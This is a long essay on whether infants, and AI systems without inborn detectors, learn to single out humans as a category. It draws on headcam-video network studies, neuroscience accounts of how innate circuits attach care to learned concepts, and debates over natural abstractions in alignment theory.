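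Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake (2024) trained several kinds of network, without labels, on about 200 hours of headcam video from a single child. On average, their best models performed about 70% as well as a strong network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The models had learned broad categories and could roughly locate objects. Training on video from the other two children gave similar results.

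Wai Keen Vong, Lake and colleagues (2024) added language by training a network to match frames from S's video with what adults were saying to the child at that moment. The training set had 600,285 frames and 37,500 utterances, according to *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues, 2025). Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture 61.6% of the time across 22 categories, compared with 25% for guessing.

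The labelled classes include hands, feet, cats, chairs and sand, but not faces or whole people, so a network's score on these tests doesn't show whether it has learned a category of person. Researchers still use the 26 classes, for instance in *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025), which trained a video network on 194 hours of recordings from the same child.

Ke and colleagues looked inside Vong's network instead. They used another network, trained on captioned internet pictures, to find which of 30,427 words best described the pictures that activated each unit. Some units matched things that never came up in the transcribed speech, such as rugs, so the network had learned some visual categories without being given their names. In a set of pictures covering 200 object classes, units matched slightly under half of the classes.

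The same network with random connections matched about 28%, more than half of the trained network's score, without any learning. This fits what Baek and colleagues found. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that some of the labels are spurious. Each test picture showed a single object on a white background, so this study, too, provides no evidence about people.

Head-camera recordings also leave out the period that probably matters most for faces. SAYCam begins at about six months, when faces have already become less common in a baby's view. BabyView, a newer collection of more than 800 hours from 31 children, begins at about the same age. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) uses BabyView to train models that connect pictures with language. Even the 221 hours from child S are only about a third of the time a typical 11-month-old has spent with faces in view.

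Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, imitated a young baby's eyesight when training neural networks. Over the first 30% of training, the images went from blurred and greyish to sharp and colourful. The training also encouraged the networks to represent neighbouring frames of a video similarly. In tests of object recognition and depth judgement, these networks did better than networks trained in the standard way. But the method changes only the quality of the images, so it does not supply the months of close-up faces that the training lacks.

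A network trained on one household also sees the same few people repeatedly, which might leave it with a category of "Mum and Dad" instead of "person". Work on objects suggests that a network may still be able to learn a general category from such repetitive input. Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025), in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, studied 87 mealtimes recorded by 14 infants between 7 and 11 months old. For eight categories, such as cups and chairs, a child's most common example accounted for 48% of the views of that category on average, and the top three accounted for 78%. But the same cup looks very different upside down or half hidden, so a baby's few examples produce clusters of similar images with links between them. When the researchers built small training sets with this structure, networks trained on them could generalise to new examples.

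The paper describes an earlier diary study by Mervis of her one-year-old son, whose experience of ducks came mostly from a lifelike toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser. A child can clearly learn something about the category from such a collection, but where the category ends depends on what the family calls a duck. Ramirez and colleagues did not test people, who, unlike cups, move, talk and change their clothes.

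### From movers to hands and gaze

In *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (2012), Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman proposed a position between a built-in human detector and no social bias at all. Hands take up little of the picture and change shape constantly, so a learner that relies on what is statistically striking may miss them. Ullman and his colleagues gave a computer model one simple bias toward "mover" events, in which a moving part of the image touches something stationary and makes it move or change.

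Suppose a hand puts a mug on a bare table. One small area of the image is still until something moves in, and after it moves away the area looks different because it now contains a mug. The model can detect this without any concept of a hand, by comparing the area before and after, and it then stores what the moving thing looked like.

Most movers in ordinary indoor video are hands, so the model learns from the stored examples what hands look like, even when they are still. It also learns from context, since a hand sits at the end of an arm. Mover events then help it learn where people are looking. Someone who picks up a mug is usually looking at it when their fingers make contact, so the model can use the direction from the face to the point of contact as the direction of gaze. With enough examples, it can estimate gaze from the appearance of a face alone.

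Ullman and colleagues reported that their model learned to detect hands and gaze from unlabelled video, and that mover events, in which one moving thing sets another in motion, were more effective for training it than the other cues they tried. The bias toward these events is an innate prior, but it doesn't specify anything about humans. A cat that knocks a glass off a shelf is a mover, and so is a rolling ball that hits a skittle. The model learns roughly the right category because the movers in the videos are mostly people.

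Infants get plenty of input for this kind of learning, since the hands they see are often handling objects. The model could also explain the deprived macaques' interest in hands. But neither point shows that infants or monkeys have a mover detector, because general learning combined with the rewards hands bring would produce the same interest.

The 2012 result matters to the argument about AI because it implies that hands are learnable without being prominent. A generic learner had the data but needed a hint to use them. This conclusion may be out of date, because self-supervised networks have improved greatly since 2012 and a current one might pick out hands from the same videos without help. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* reported a gain from teaching animacy and goals first. This suggests that learning such concepts first still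 helps when data are limited, but it does not show that a larger network with more data would miss them.

### A person or a collection of parts

The networks in these experiments represented faces, hands and many kinds of object. The experiments did not test whether a network puts a face, a hand and the back of a coat into one category.

| Experiment | Training input | What the tests covered |
|---|---|---|
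| Baek and colleagues | None | Faces against other kinds of picture |
| Xu and colleagues | Labelled photographs without faces | Recognising faces and telling them apart |
| Vong and colleagues | One child's video and the speech around it | 22 categories, including hands and feet |
| Ke and colleagues | The same network as Vong's | 200 classes of single objects |
| Cai and colleagues | Videos of objects, or one child's video | Objects and depth |
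| Ullman and colleagues | Videos, with a bias towards movers | Hands and direction of gaze |

The comparison between networks and two-month-olds' brains has the same gap, because its pictures contained no people. The network trained on YouTube stills is a partial exception because it was sensitive to faces and to bodies, but that sensitivity does not amount to a concept that covers both.

It is also unclear how "person" would rank against other categories. Jayaraman and colleagues infer that young babies see no other single kind of thing, such as a cup or a dog, as often as they see faces, but they counted only faces. Frequency is an imperfect guide in any case. A contrastive network learns what distinguishes one picture from another, so a feature that appears in every frame is as useless to it as one that never appears. For a feature present in a share p of frames, the information it provides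 is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is one half. Some part of another person appears in 39.6% of frames, which gives 0.97 bits. A face in 8.8% of frames, as in the oldest infants' recordings, gives 0.43. By this measure the presence of a person is about as informative as a yes-or-no feature can be. Whether a network would extract it is another matter, since "a hand, a knee or a face" is a harder feature to compute than "a lot of green".

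Video from a camera on a baby's head reflects the choices of the baby and its parents. A fair test would therefore compare networks trained on it with networks trained on video from the same homes, taken by a camera that moves without regard to people. Neither set of videos should include speech or labels, which could teach the category directly.

Researchers usually examine a trained network by fitting a simple classifier to its representations, using labelled examples of people and other things. This shows that "person" is learnable. To find out whether the category is prominent, they could have an algorithm sort the representations into groups without labels and count how many groups it needs before people get their own. They could also measure how early in training the category appears and how many labelled examples the classifier needs. Both measurements are hard to interpret without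 a comparison, so the test should include an untrained network and other categories that appear equally often and at similar sizes.

To test whether a network has learned a category of person, researchers need pictures of people that look unlike one another and pictures of other things that resemble people. The network should group a hand, a face and a figure seen from behind, and separate them from a shop dummy, a monkey and a coat on a hook. If it groups faces with dolls' faces and hands with cups, it has learned parts and contexts instead. Researchers should use the same pictures to test networks with different architectures and objectives, because agreement between copies of one design shows only that the design tends to produce that grouping.

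## How an inborn detector could attach care to a learned concept

A network that passed such a test would classify people correctly but might still be indifferent to what happens to them. Children, by contrast, become attached to their carers and later mind when other people are hurt. Since this happens in every society, genes presumably contribute something. Yet infants seem to learn much of what they know about people after birth. How can genes attach a feeling to a concept that the child will not have for months?

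### A concept with no fixed address

Suppose that when a child thinks of a person, a few thousand particular neurons in its cortex become active together. Which neurons do so depends on what the child has seen and heard, and on accidents of how its brain grew. To make children care about people through a direct connection to these neurons, the genes would have to route it to different neurons in each child.

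The genome is also too small to specify the brain's connections one by one. It has about 3 billion letters, which hold at most 6 billion bits, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, or about 17,000 for every bit. This ratio alone does not rule out detailed inborn wiring, because a short set of rules can produce a complex structure. But genes cannot contain information about what a particular child will experience.

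Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made the argument in 2022 by comparing evolution with an engineer who wants an AI system to value trees. The engineer can expect the system to learn a concept of trees. But nobody can tell before training which of the system's connections will represent that concept, so nobody can write a program in advance that reads off how many trees the system thinks there are. Turner thought evolution faced the same obstacle with the brain, and he inferred that genes cannot build a circuit that fires when, and only when, someone is thinking about a particular thing, such as death or their family.

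The cells that carry signals from the eye sit in predictable places, so genes can target them and could connect them to a circuit that detects a cute face and triggers a reward. Turner concluded that the inborn machinery is fairly simple and that complicated human values develop from it through learning.

Turner at first gave less than a 4% chance that evolution had built a circuit to check whether someone is thinking about other people. After talking to Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, he gave about 8% to the broader claim that genes have access to several interesting mental events. In August 2022 he lowered this to 3%, partly because of a 1950s criticism of Konrad Lorenz's theory of instinct. Lorenz had called a chick's pecking innate, and the psychologist Daniel Lehrman replied that it develops from movements the chick makes inside the egg. Lehrman's argument is a good reason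 to distrust the word "innate", but it has little bearing on whether genes can find a learned concept. All three percentages are Turner's personal judgements.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as reaching a concept. One of Turner's critics suggested that genes could build a face detector, store the face a child sees most often and link it to reward. Turner accepted that this could happen but denied that it would locate the child's concept of family. The difference affects whom the child would care about, because a child wired this way would love whoever was around most often, including an adoptive parent or a nanny, and would need to learn the rest.

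### Where blind people keep their concept of a person

Turner considered whether genes could get around this problem by targeting the part of the brain where the concept of a person forms, if that part is roughly the same in everyone. He rejected the idea because, he said, the brains of people born blind develop "dramatically different functional areas". A circuit wired to the usual location would miss the concept in their brains, and they would lack an important source of concern for others. Since blind people do not lack this concern, he reasoned that such a circuit either does not exist or does not matter much.

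In studies, blind adults' brains respond to the sound and feel of faces in roughly the usual places, so the genes have a more predictable target than Turner assumed.

It is still a vague target, because those places may not be reserved for faces in blind people, and a response to faces is only one part of a concept of a person. Steven Byrnes, a neuroscience and AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, makes a similar point about the concept of death. He accepts that most people may store it in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps to within a millimetre, but doubts that they use the same neurons, since a cubic millimetre of cortex contains tens of thousands. Turner's argument from blindness fails, but this narrower argument can still support his conclusion.

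Blindness is also a problem for the kind of mechanism Turner does accept. A cute-face detector connected to the eye would do nothing for a child born blind, who still comes to love its parents. The macaques whose carers wore masks had heard and smelled other monkeys, and they also settled into ordinary social groups. Any plausible account of how genes produce attachment therefore needs more than one cue.

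### Proxy matching

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, replied to Turner that evolution must have solved the problem repeatedly, because a general learning system is of little use to an animal unless its inborn drives can connect to what it learns. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, he calls the likely solution "correlation-guided proxy matching", which works in four stages.

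1. An older part of the brain contains an inborn circuit that crudely approximates some concept, for instance by responding to face-like patterns.
2. The cortex starts without the concept and learns it from experience, by predicting its input.
3. During a critical period, the inborn circuit and the newly learned one tend to fire at the same times. This correlation allows the brain to find the learned circuit and connect it to the drive.
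4. The learned circuit takes over, and the drive becomes more accurate as the concept improves.

An electrician can identify an unlabelled switch in much the same way, by flicking switches while someone in the kitchen calls out when the light changes. During the critical period, the inborn circuit only has to match the right concept better than it matches any other concept the brain has formed by then, so it can be a poor description of a person.

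Cannell's model case is imprinting, in which a learned picture of the mother replaces a crude circuit that responds to large moving things nearby. The circuit can be matched to the wrong animal, as when Lorenz's goslings followed him instead of their mother.

Cannell extends the idea to lust, fear and empathy. Inborn detectors for facial expressions, pupil size and tone of voice could give the brain crude signs of what another person is feeling, and the brain could use these signs to find its learned concepts of other people's emotions. Decades of experiments support imprinting. The extension to empathy is a guess, though it is consistent with the fact that people usually feel more for those they know well.

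### How accurate the detector has to be

Proxy matching should work better when faces are common in what a baby sees. Suppose an inborn detector fires on 80% of views that contain a face and on 5% of other views. If 25% of the baby's views contain a face, about 84% of the detector's firings will be to faces. If only 1% do, the figure drops to about 14%.

A rate of 14% need not be a serious problem if the false alarms come from hundreds of different things, because none of them will correlate with the detector's firing as strongly as faces do. A single object that reliably sets off the detector is a bigger problem. For example, a toy with three dark spots might appear, without a face, in 2% of views and trigger the detector every time. The table compares how strongly the detector's firing correlates with faces and with the toy, where 1 means the two always occur together and 0 means they are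 unrelated.

| | Faces in 25% of views | Faces in 1% of views |
|---|---|---|
| Firings that are really faces | 84% | 14% |
| Correlation between detector and faces | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Correlation between detector and toy | 0.26 | 0.58 |

A brain that connected its drive only to the best match would attach it to faces in the first home and the toy in the second. If it could connect the drive to several concepts, it would include the toy in both homes. The strong attachment some children have to a teddy bear may make that plausible.

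### From crude detectors to a signal for people

In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes calls proxy matching "very much on the right track", though he disagrees with some details. His own *Neuroscience of human social instincts* is the fullest attempt to explain how such a mechanism might produce care for people. He revised it as a 2026 preprint with the same title, whose third version appeared in May.

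Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, starts out nearly random and learns during life. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits, including those for hunger and pain. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an Asterisk essay that draws on Byrnes's work, similarly suggests that evolution probably built many specific training signals, which teach different parts of the cortex what the animal needs to learn.

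The account begins with crude detectors in the Steering Subsystem for human faces, voices and ways of walking. Byrnes expects them to respond to simple patterns of blobs and movement. He writes that what people call an inborn face detector really detects three dark blobs in a rough triangle, and he doubts that the superior colliculus is large or precise enough to do better.

Byrnes proposes that when any of these detectors fires, it triggers the same signal, which he calls "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of the same species). His main evidence is that nearly all animals have inborn behaviours towards members of their species, such as mating, parenting and huddling, so their brains must have some way to recognise their own kind. This is strong evidence for detectors but weaker evidence for a single signal that combines them, because separate circuits for mating and parenting could each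 use their own cues.

The next part of the account is what Byrnes calls a short-term predictor, a small group of neurons that learns to forecast the signal from whatever the cortex is representing at that moment. The simplest textbook version of such a learner is

y = Σ wᵢcᵢ  and  Δwᵢ = η (s − y) cᵢ

Here cᵢ is the activity of one input from the cortex, wᵢ is the strength of its connection and y is the prediction. The inborn signal s is 1 when a detector has fired and 0 otherwise, and η sets the speed of learning. When the prediction is too low, the connections from active inputs grow stronger.

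The genes determine where the predictor is, and it receives input from large parts of the cortex. The genes do not need to specify which of those inputs will come to represent people, because learning strengthens the connections from those inputs. For example, the inputs that represent a baby's grandmother are active when her face sets off a detector, so their connections to the predictor grow stronger.

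After enough learning, the prediction can trigger the signal by itself. A child who hears their grandmother's car, or only thinks of her, will then have the same inborn reaction as if she had walked in. Byrnes compares this to fear of spiders, where people who hear that a spider is behind them feel nervous without seeing it.

Attention determines what the predictor learns. If a baby is staring at a lamp when a face appears at the edge of its view, the predictor might connect the detector's signal to the lamp. Byrnes therefore proposes that the detector also turns the eyes and thoughts towards whatever set it off, and that the predictor stops learning while a person is imagining or remembering. Newborns do turn their eyes and heads to follow face-like patterns, as the first part of this proposal requires.

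Byrnes's model of imprinting in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* uses the same parts. A crude detector trains a predictor for "mother" when the gosling is about 13 to 16 hours old. The predictor then permanently stops learning, so it keeps responding to whatever the gosling saw during those hours. Byrnes finds the sketch plausible but says he has not read enough of the literature to know whether it is correct.

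### From noticing people to caring about them

The signal only marks that a person is present or in mind. Byrnes explains how it could lead to concern by supposing that it briefly reduces attention to one's own bodily sensations. Any feeling that the cortex represents in that instant then probably belongs to the other person. A second predictor, which has learned from the child's own pleasure and distress, converts that feeling into a form that the Steering Subsystem can use. The child therefore has an inborn response to someone else seeming happy or miserable.

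Whether that response is kind depends on another setting, which runs from friend to enemy. The other person's pleasure is rewarding and their pain unpleasant if they are a friend, but the reverse holds for an enemy, so the same circuit produces spite. Byrnes also sketches how a crude detector for adults could make small children afraid of strangers until they learn from experience that a particular adult is safe.

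So on the most detailed account available, an inborn ability to recognise people is not enough to make a child care about them. A child who recognised every human being as human could still enjoy the suffering of some of them, as adults sometimes do.

Byrnes is less confident about the later steps than the earlier ones. He regards the detectors and predictors as nearly certain, feels "pretty good" about the role of attention and the reading of other people's feelings, and calls the circuit for compassion and spite speculative and oversimplified at best. He cites experiments in which rats freed other rats from restraints, but only when they were on friendly terms. He grants that something simpler could explain this, such as an inborn liking for the happy squeaks of other rats.

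### Whether the problem exists

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, thinks Turner made the problem look harder than it is. Long before animals had a cortex, evolution had built circuits that kept bodies fed, warm and away from danger. When the cortex appeared, evolution connected it to those circuits, mainly through signals from inside the body. The cortex learns partly by predicting these signals, so its concepts are tied to the body's needs from the beginning. Imagining a dangerous-looking person with a weapon triggers the body's old alarm response, and this does not require genes that locate the concept of a weapon.

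This is a good explanation of how feelings become linked to learned concepts in general. Turner agreed that he should have discussed the older circuits, but asked what evidence shows that they give genes access to abstract concepts. He also did not see how they make love for family easier to explain. Warmth and a full stomach do not distinguish a mother from a blanket and a bottle. A baby can become attached to its mother through them if she usually provides them, which may be why the deprived macaques were so interested in hands. An attachment formed this way extends to whatever brings comfort and excludes people who do not.

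Shard theory, which Turner and Quintin Pope developed partly from the inaccessibility argument, holds that human values grow through learning from crude inborn rewards. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected that genes can produce a trait without scanning the finished result. Genetic variants that happen to build a better heart or spine spread, and he wrote that if the inaccessibility argument were sound, evolution could not have shaped hearts or spines either.

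The analogy with organs misses the main point, because a heart's position does not depend on what the child learns. Pope replied that the argument concerns how an inborn circuit can connect to something the brain has learned. The argument restricts the possible mechanisms but is compatible with genes influencing values.

Miller also objects on empirical grounds, citing a 2015 analysis of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. On average, genetic differences accounted for 49% of the variation in a trait. Political values are about 40% heritable, and studies have also found some heritability in empathy and moral attitudes. He thinks these findings count against a theory in which genes supply only a few simple rewards.

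Twin studies do not count very strongly against this account. Byrnes points out that people whose genes make different things rewarding will tend to settle into different ways of living and thinking, which would also explain why heritability rises with age. Heritability also measures only differences between people. If an inborn mechanism made every child care about its parents equally, the heritability of that care would be zero, because there would be no variation to explain. Twin studies therefore cannot show whether genes act directly on the concept of a person or only train a predictor for it.

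Miller also describes an idea from the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby that fits proxy matching well. In their view, natural selection leaves out of the genome whatever a developing brain can count on finding in its surroundings. A baby's surroundings reliably include people.

### How much of this infants confirm

The crude detector has the most support. Newborns follow face-like patterns within minutes of birth. The cause could be a rough face template or a preference for top-heavy patterns, but this matters little for these accounts, since either would pick out faces most of the time. Byrnes's name for the signal is more specific than the detectors justify, because monkey faces and calls seem to interest newborns as much as human ones do, and a walking hen attracts them too. A signal built from these cues would mean roughly "something alive may be here".

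The location of the detector is less certain. Byrnes places the visual calculations in or near the superior colliculus, but in adult monkeys the preference for faces there may depend on the visual cortex. That dependence would be hard to reconcile with a strict division between an inborn brainstem and a cortex that starts out nearly random, unless newborns use a different route or the earliest visual areas of the cortex are partly organized at birth.

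Timing is another difficulty, because babies' tendency to follow face-like patterns fades after the first month, when their categories are still rough. If the detector stops working at that age, proxy matching can attach care only to an early concept of a face, and the child must build the rest of its concept of a person around that. Alternatively, the detector may go on training the cortex after it has stopped visibly steering the eyes. The superior colliculus of adult monkeys responds preferentially to faces, which makes this plausible but does not show that the signal trains the cortex.

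In one study, newborns preferred their mother's face to a stranger's only if they had heard her voice since birth. This looks like the kind of learning that Byrnes describes, with the voice prompting them to learn the face. A signal triggered by both voices and faces would produce this preference, but so would ordinary association, because babies hear their mother's voice in the womb and could link her face to that familiar sound.

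None of the infant experiments tests the most important step for care, in which the signal fires when nobody is in view. An experimenter could train babies to associate one sound with the arrival of an unfamiliar person and another with an equally interesting toy, then measure their heart rate or brain activity when each sound plays alone. A reaction specific to the sound that predicts a person would support the account, especially if it also occurred for people the babies had never learned to associate with food or comfort.

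The evidence on concern for others is weaker still. Nine-week-olds smile more at a person than at a doll, but this social response doesn't show that they care what happens to the person. The large replication found no preference for helpers. Babies could also become interested in their parents without an inborn detector. Cannell thinks that children learn very early how much of their world depends on their parents' thoughts and wishes, and that much of their social motivation grows from trying to influence them. A child who attended to people only for that reason would have a prominent and fairly accurate concept of them, but no reason yet to care about anyone who could not affect its life.

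## Whether a learner without inborn detectors would single out humans

An AI system has no inborn detector for faces or voices unless an engineer builds one. It might still learn to pick out people during training, and infants' ability to do so seemed to be evidence that it would. The strength of that evidence depends on how infants do it.

### What each answer about infants implies

If infants find people by learning alone, other learners should be able to as well, provided their data resemble a baby's in the ways that matter. The macaques whose carers wore masks came to prefer hands, so changing the data was enough to change what stood out to them. A system that learned only from cameras in an automated warehouse would have little reason to pick out people.

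If inborn detectors do the work, infants' attention reveals little about a system that has none.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the answer matters. Take the claim that a general learner with a baby's data would single out humans, and start at even odds. Assume that a detector makes infants attend to people regardless. Without one, they attend with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. If d is the probability that infants have such a detector, their attention multiplies the odds on the claim by

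(d + 0.9(1 − d)) / (d + 0.1(1 − d))

| Probability of a detector | Odds multiplied by | Resulting probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8 | 83% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 63% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 52% |

Someone who is nearly sure that infants have an inborn detector should therefore barely move from even odds on the claim. The multiplier never falls below 1, so a detector is not evidence against the claim either.

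The answer may also be mixed, with a crude inborn bias that turns newborns' eyes towards face-like things and ordinary learning that builds the category. A learner without that bias would need something else to direct it towards humans. Many AI systems learn from pictures and text that people made, and people's own bias towards faces affects what they choose to photograph and write about. The mixed answer therefore favours convergence on the category for systems trained on human records and leaves the question open for systems trained on raw sensor data.

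It is less encouraging about care. In proxy matching, the inborn detector also marks which learned concept a drive should attach to. Pictures of people cannot replace the detector in this role, because an AI system may have no social drive to attach.

### Wentworth's case for "human"

Wentworth's optimism starts from the example of trees. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain all the information about its trees, but no part of it would represent a tree, so anyone who wanted to use trees as a goal would still have to specify which molecules belonged to them. Neural networks that learn to predict their data are more convenient. Across a variety of designs and data sets, researchers have found single units, or simple combinations of units, that respond to trees.

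In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth argues that real systems can handle only so much information, so they have to rely on summaries such as "tree". He thinks "human" is also a natural abstraction, because it summarises whatever about one human helps to predict humans elsewhere. Human values would then be a property of humans, just as a branching pattern is a property of trees.

He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would represent human values simply and, if so, a 10% to 20% chance that further training would make a system act on those values. The product is 7% to 14%, consistent with his overall estimate of about 10%. He later gave at least 85% to the narrower claim that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but was less certain that human values themselves are one.

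"Human" should be easier to learn than "human values", so the more optimistic of these figures are the ones that apply to whether an AI system will have the category. His low estimate for the second stage is about what the system will do with it.

### Gaps in the theory

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, three AI safety researchers, published a long critique of Wentworth's programme in 2023. They agreed that how far AI systems share human concepts matters greatly for alignment, but thought the theorems did little to settle that question.

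The theorems cover how much information a summary contains but not the form in which it is stored. Some mathematical functions scramble a message in a way that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled message contains all the original information but is useless to a reader. An AI system might likewise contain everything there is to know about humans in a form that no one could find and later training could not easily use. Wentworth agreed that the theorems don't address the form of storage.

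Wentworth did not accept a second objection, that the results depend on how one divides up the world. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, a physicist who records their positions can tell from either one which side the other particle is on. If she instead records their midpoint and the distance between them, those two numbers need not share any information, although the particles are the same. Wentworth replied that physical space provides a preferred division, into neighbouring patches. The critics were not persuaded, because physicists find midpoints reasonable too.

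I think Wentworth has the stronger argument for a robot with cameras, because a person's body is one connected patch of space. A language model learns from documents, and it is far from obvious that these would lead it to single out people.

The critics also pointed out that the theorems describe information that survives at unlimited distance, whereas most useful concepts work over limited distances. A gear's rotation matters across a workshop but not in another galaxy. A person's influence is also limited, so whether "human" is a useful concept depends on the scale at which a learner makes predictions. A system that forecasts traffic for a whole city may need only cars and crowds.

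Neural networks trained on images often develop similar features, but separate training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that image classifiers could do well on ordinary photographs after learning only from patterns that mean nothing to people, and that those patterns also worked for networks of other designs. Networks can therefore converge on features that no human would choose. *Abstractions are not Natural* is part of a related line of criticism, which holds that useful abstractions depend on the observer.

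### Later theorems about shared concepts

Wentworth and David Lorell have since developed the theory of natural latents. A latent is something a learner infers without observing it directly, such as the temperature of a gas. For two sets of observations X₁ and X₂, a latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0

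The first condition means that once someone knows Λ, neither set of observations helps them predict the other. The second condition means that either set alone is enough to work out Λ. Temperature meets both conditions for two distant parts of a gas at equilibrium, because a thermometer gives the same reading in either part and the molecules have nothing else in common. *Natural Latents* proves that if one learner's latent meets these conditions, any other learner's latent that explains the link between the same observations must determine the first learner's latent. Natural latents do not always exist.

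"Human" looks promising on this test. Let X₁ and X₂ be two large groups of strangers, and let Λ be the general facts about people, such as how long they live and that they talk. A learner could work out Λ from either group, and once it knew Λ, one group would reveal little more about the other.

However, this example starts with observations already sorted into people and other things. The theorem assumes that the two learners divide the observations in the same way and make the same predictions about them. The same reasoning would also make "mammal" a natural latent, and perhaps "adult who posts online". This reasoning supports the idea that humans form a natural category, but it doesn't show that a learner would single out exactly that category.

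A further problem is that learners who approximately agree can have very different natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million bits. One observer is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of roughly one in 2⁵⁰, so about 50 bits of evidence would change either observer's mind, which is very little compared with a million. Yet the first observer's natural latent contains the whole message and the second's contains nothing.

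Wentworth and Lorell found a partial remedy. If each observer constructs the latent in a particular way, the two nearly agree on what any given value would imply, though the general guarantee weakens as the number of variables grows. A commenter doubted that training data and human experience differ in the way the two observers' beliefs do. The doubt seems justified for ordinary facts about people, which both cover extensively.

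The newest result shows that the theory is still far from practical guarantees. In August 2026, Lorell's *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* announced a computer-checked proof that if a good stochastic latent exists, so does a deterministic one whose total error is at most a fixed multiple of the first's. A stochastic latent involves some randomness, while a deterministic one is fully determined by the observations, as a category is. A year earlier, Lorell and Wentworth thought they had proved a multiple of 9, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw in the proof. The new proof, which Lorell produced with the help of language models, gave 1,771, and contributors soon reduced it to 96. Numerical tests suggest that the true value is near 2.

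The size of the multiple matters because a yes-or-no category such as "human" carries at most one bit. If the stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, a multiple of 1,771 allows the deterministic latent an error of up to 17.7 bits, and a multiple of 96 allows up to 0.96 bits, so neither guarantee is much use for such a category. A multiple of 2 would limit the error to 0.02 bits.

### What a category is worth to a predictor

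One objection to Wentworth is that AI systems will share human concepts only if they start with similar priors. He answered that data should overwhelm an extremely wide range of priors. A learner that starts with odds of a million to one against a hypothesis needs only about 20 independent observations, each favouring it two to one, to reach even odds, since 2²⁰ is about a million. On this view, an inborn detector only speeds up learning.

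The reply works when the data favour one hypothesis over another. It is weaker when several categories are all real and the learner has to decide which to represent first. For example, "human", "animal" and "thing with a face" all describe a baby's surroundings accurately. A learner with limited capacity will do best to start with whichever improves its predictions most.

A rough measure of a category's value is how often it applies, multiplied by the bits it saves each time. Saving 8 bits means narrowing 256 equally likely possibilities to one. As an invented example, if a person appears in 25% of scenes and a hammer in 0.1%, and each category saves 8 bits when it applies, "person" saves an average of 2 bits per scene and "hammer" saves 0.008. "Person" is then worth 250 times as much, although a hammer is no harder to recognise.

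Those figures describe a home. A camera above a carpenter's bench might show a hammer in 20% of scenes and a recognisable person in 2%. That would reverse the order, giving 1.6 bits for "hammer" and 0.16 for "person". How prominent a category is depends on the data, and a learner without social priors has no way to correct for an unusual camera position.

More data reduces the difference but does not remove it. Suppose that learning either category uses 10,000 bits of the learner's capacity. In the home, "person" saves that many bits after 5,000 scenes, and "hammer" does so after 1.25 million. A large modern network sees enough scenes to learn both, so it will probably learn "human" eventually. The order of learning still matters if later training builds on what the network learned first.

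### Agents and authors

Another category might provide much of the same saving as "human". Suppose people appear in 25% of scenes, and animals or self-moving machines appear without people in another 15%. "Human" saves an average of 2 bits per scene, as before. If "agent" saves 6 bits whenever anything acts towards a goal, it saves an average of 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 bits per scene, so the learner should adopt it first. Adding "human" then saves only the remaining 2 bits in a quarter of scenes, an average of 0.5 bits per scene. A learner could reasonably treat humans as one kind of agent and give the distinction little importance.

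For a language model, the useful category may be "author". Every document has an author, and guessing whether that author is a lawyer or an angry ten-year-old helps a great deal in predicting the next sentence. Until recently nearly every author was human, so the label "human" did little to distinguish documents. Machine-written text makes the label informative. If machines wrote 10% of documents and the model could tell which, the label would supply about 0.47 bits per document on average.

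The best reply is that people are also the main subject of what people write. To predict a hospital report or a divorce novel, a model has to learn that humans fall ill and get jealous, whoever wrote the text. It will probably learn a detailed category for the people that texts describe, as well as one for authors. The two categories pick out different people in a fictional diary, because the author is human and the narrator does not exist.

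Recent tests suggest that language models do not simply adopt human concepts, although none of these tests examines the category "human". *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the properties that models and people associate with abstract concepts. Models relied more on verbal associations and less on feelings and inner states than people did. The best model's correlation with people's answers averaged about 0.37, against an estimated ceiling of 0.97 for humans, and larger models did not reliably do better. Models from different companies agreed much more with one another than with people. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), which used coloured-grid puzzles, models' explanations mentioned individual cells or rows more often, and objects less often, than people's did. The models it tested, such as OpenAI's o3, are now well behind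 the best, but the results still show that a right answer can rest on a different concept. *Asking without Telling* (2020) did look at people specifically, and found that much older models separated named persons from other named things without labels for that distinction.

### Who would count as human

A system could have a prominent category that fits most people it meets and still go wrong at the edges. Three-month-olds let cats into their category of people, and ten-month-olds treated dolls as human. A category that depended heavily on one cue would make predictable mistakes:

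| Main cue | Wrongly included | Wrongly left out |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | Portraits, dolls, animated characters | Someone seen from behind or wearing a mask |
| Voices | Recordings, voice assistants | People who sign or cannot speak |
| Human-like text | Chatbots, characters in novels | Babies, adults who cannot read or write |

Capable systems have good reason to combine cues, because a model that confused a character in a novel with a living person would make bad predictions about who votes or needs dental care. Learning to predict better should therefore make a system's concept of a human more precise, which is a strong argument for Wentworth's view.

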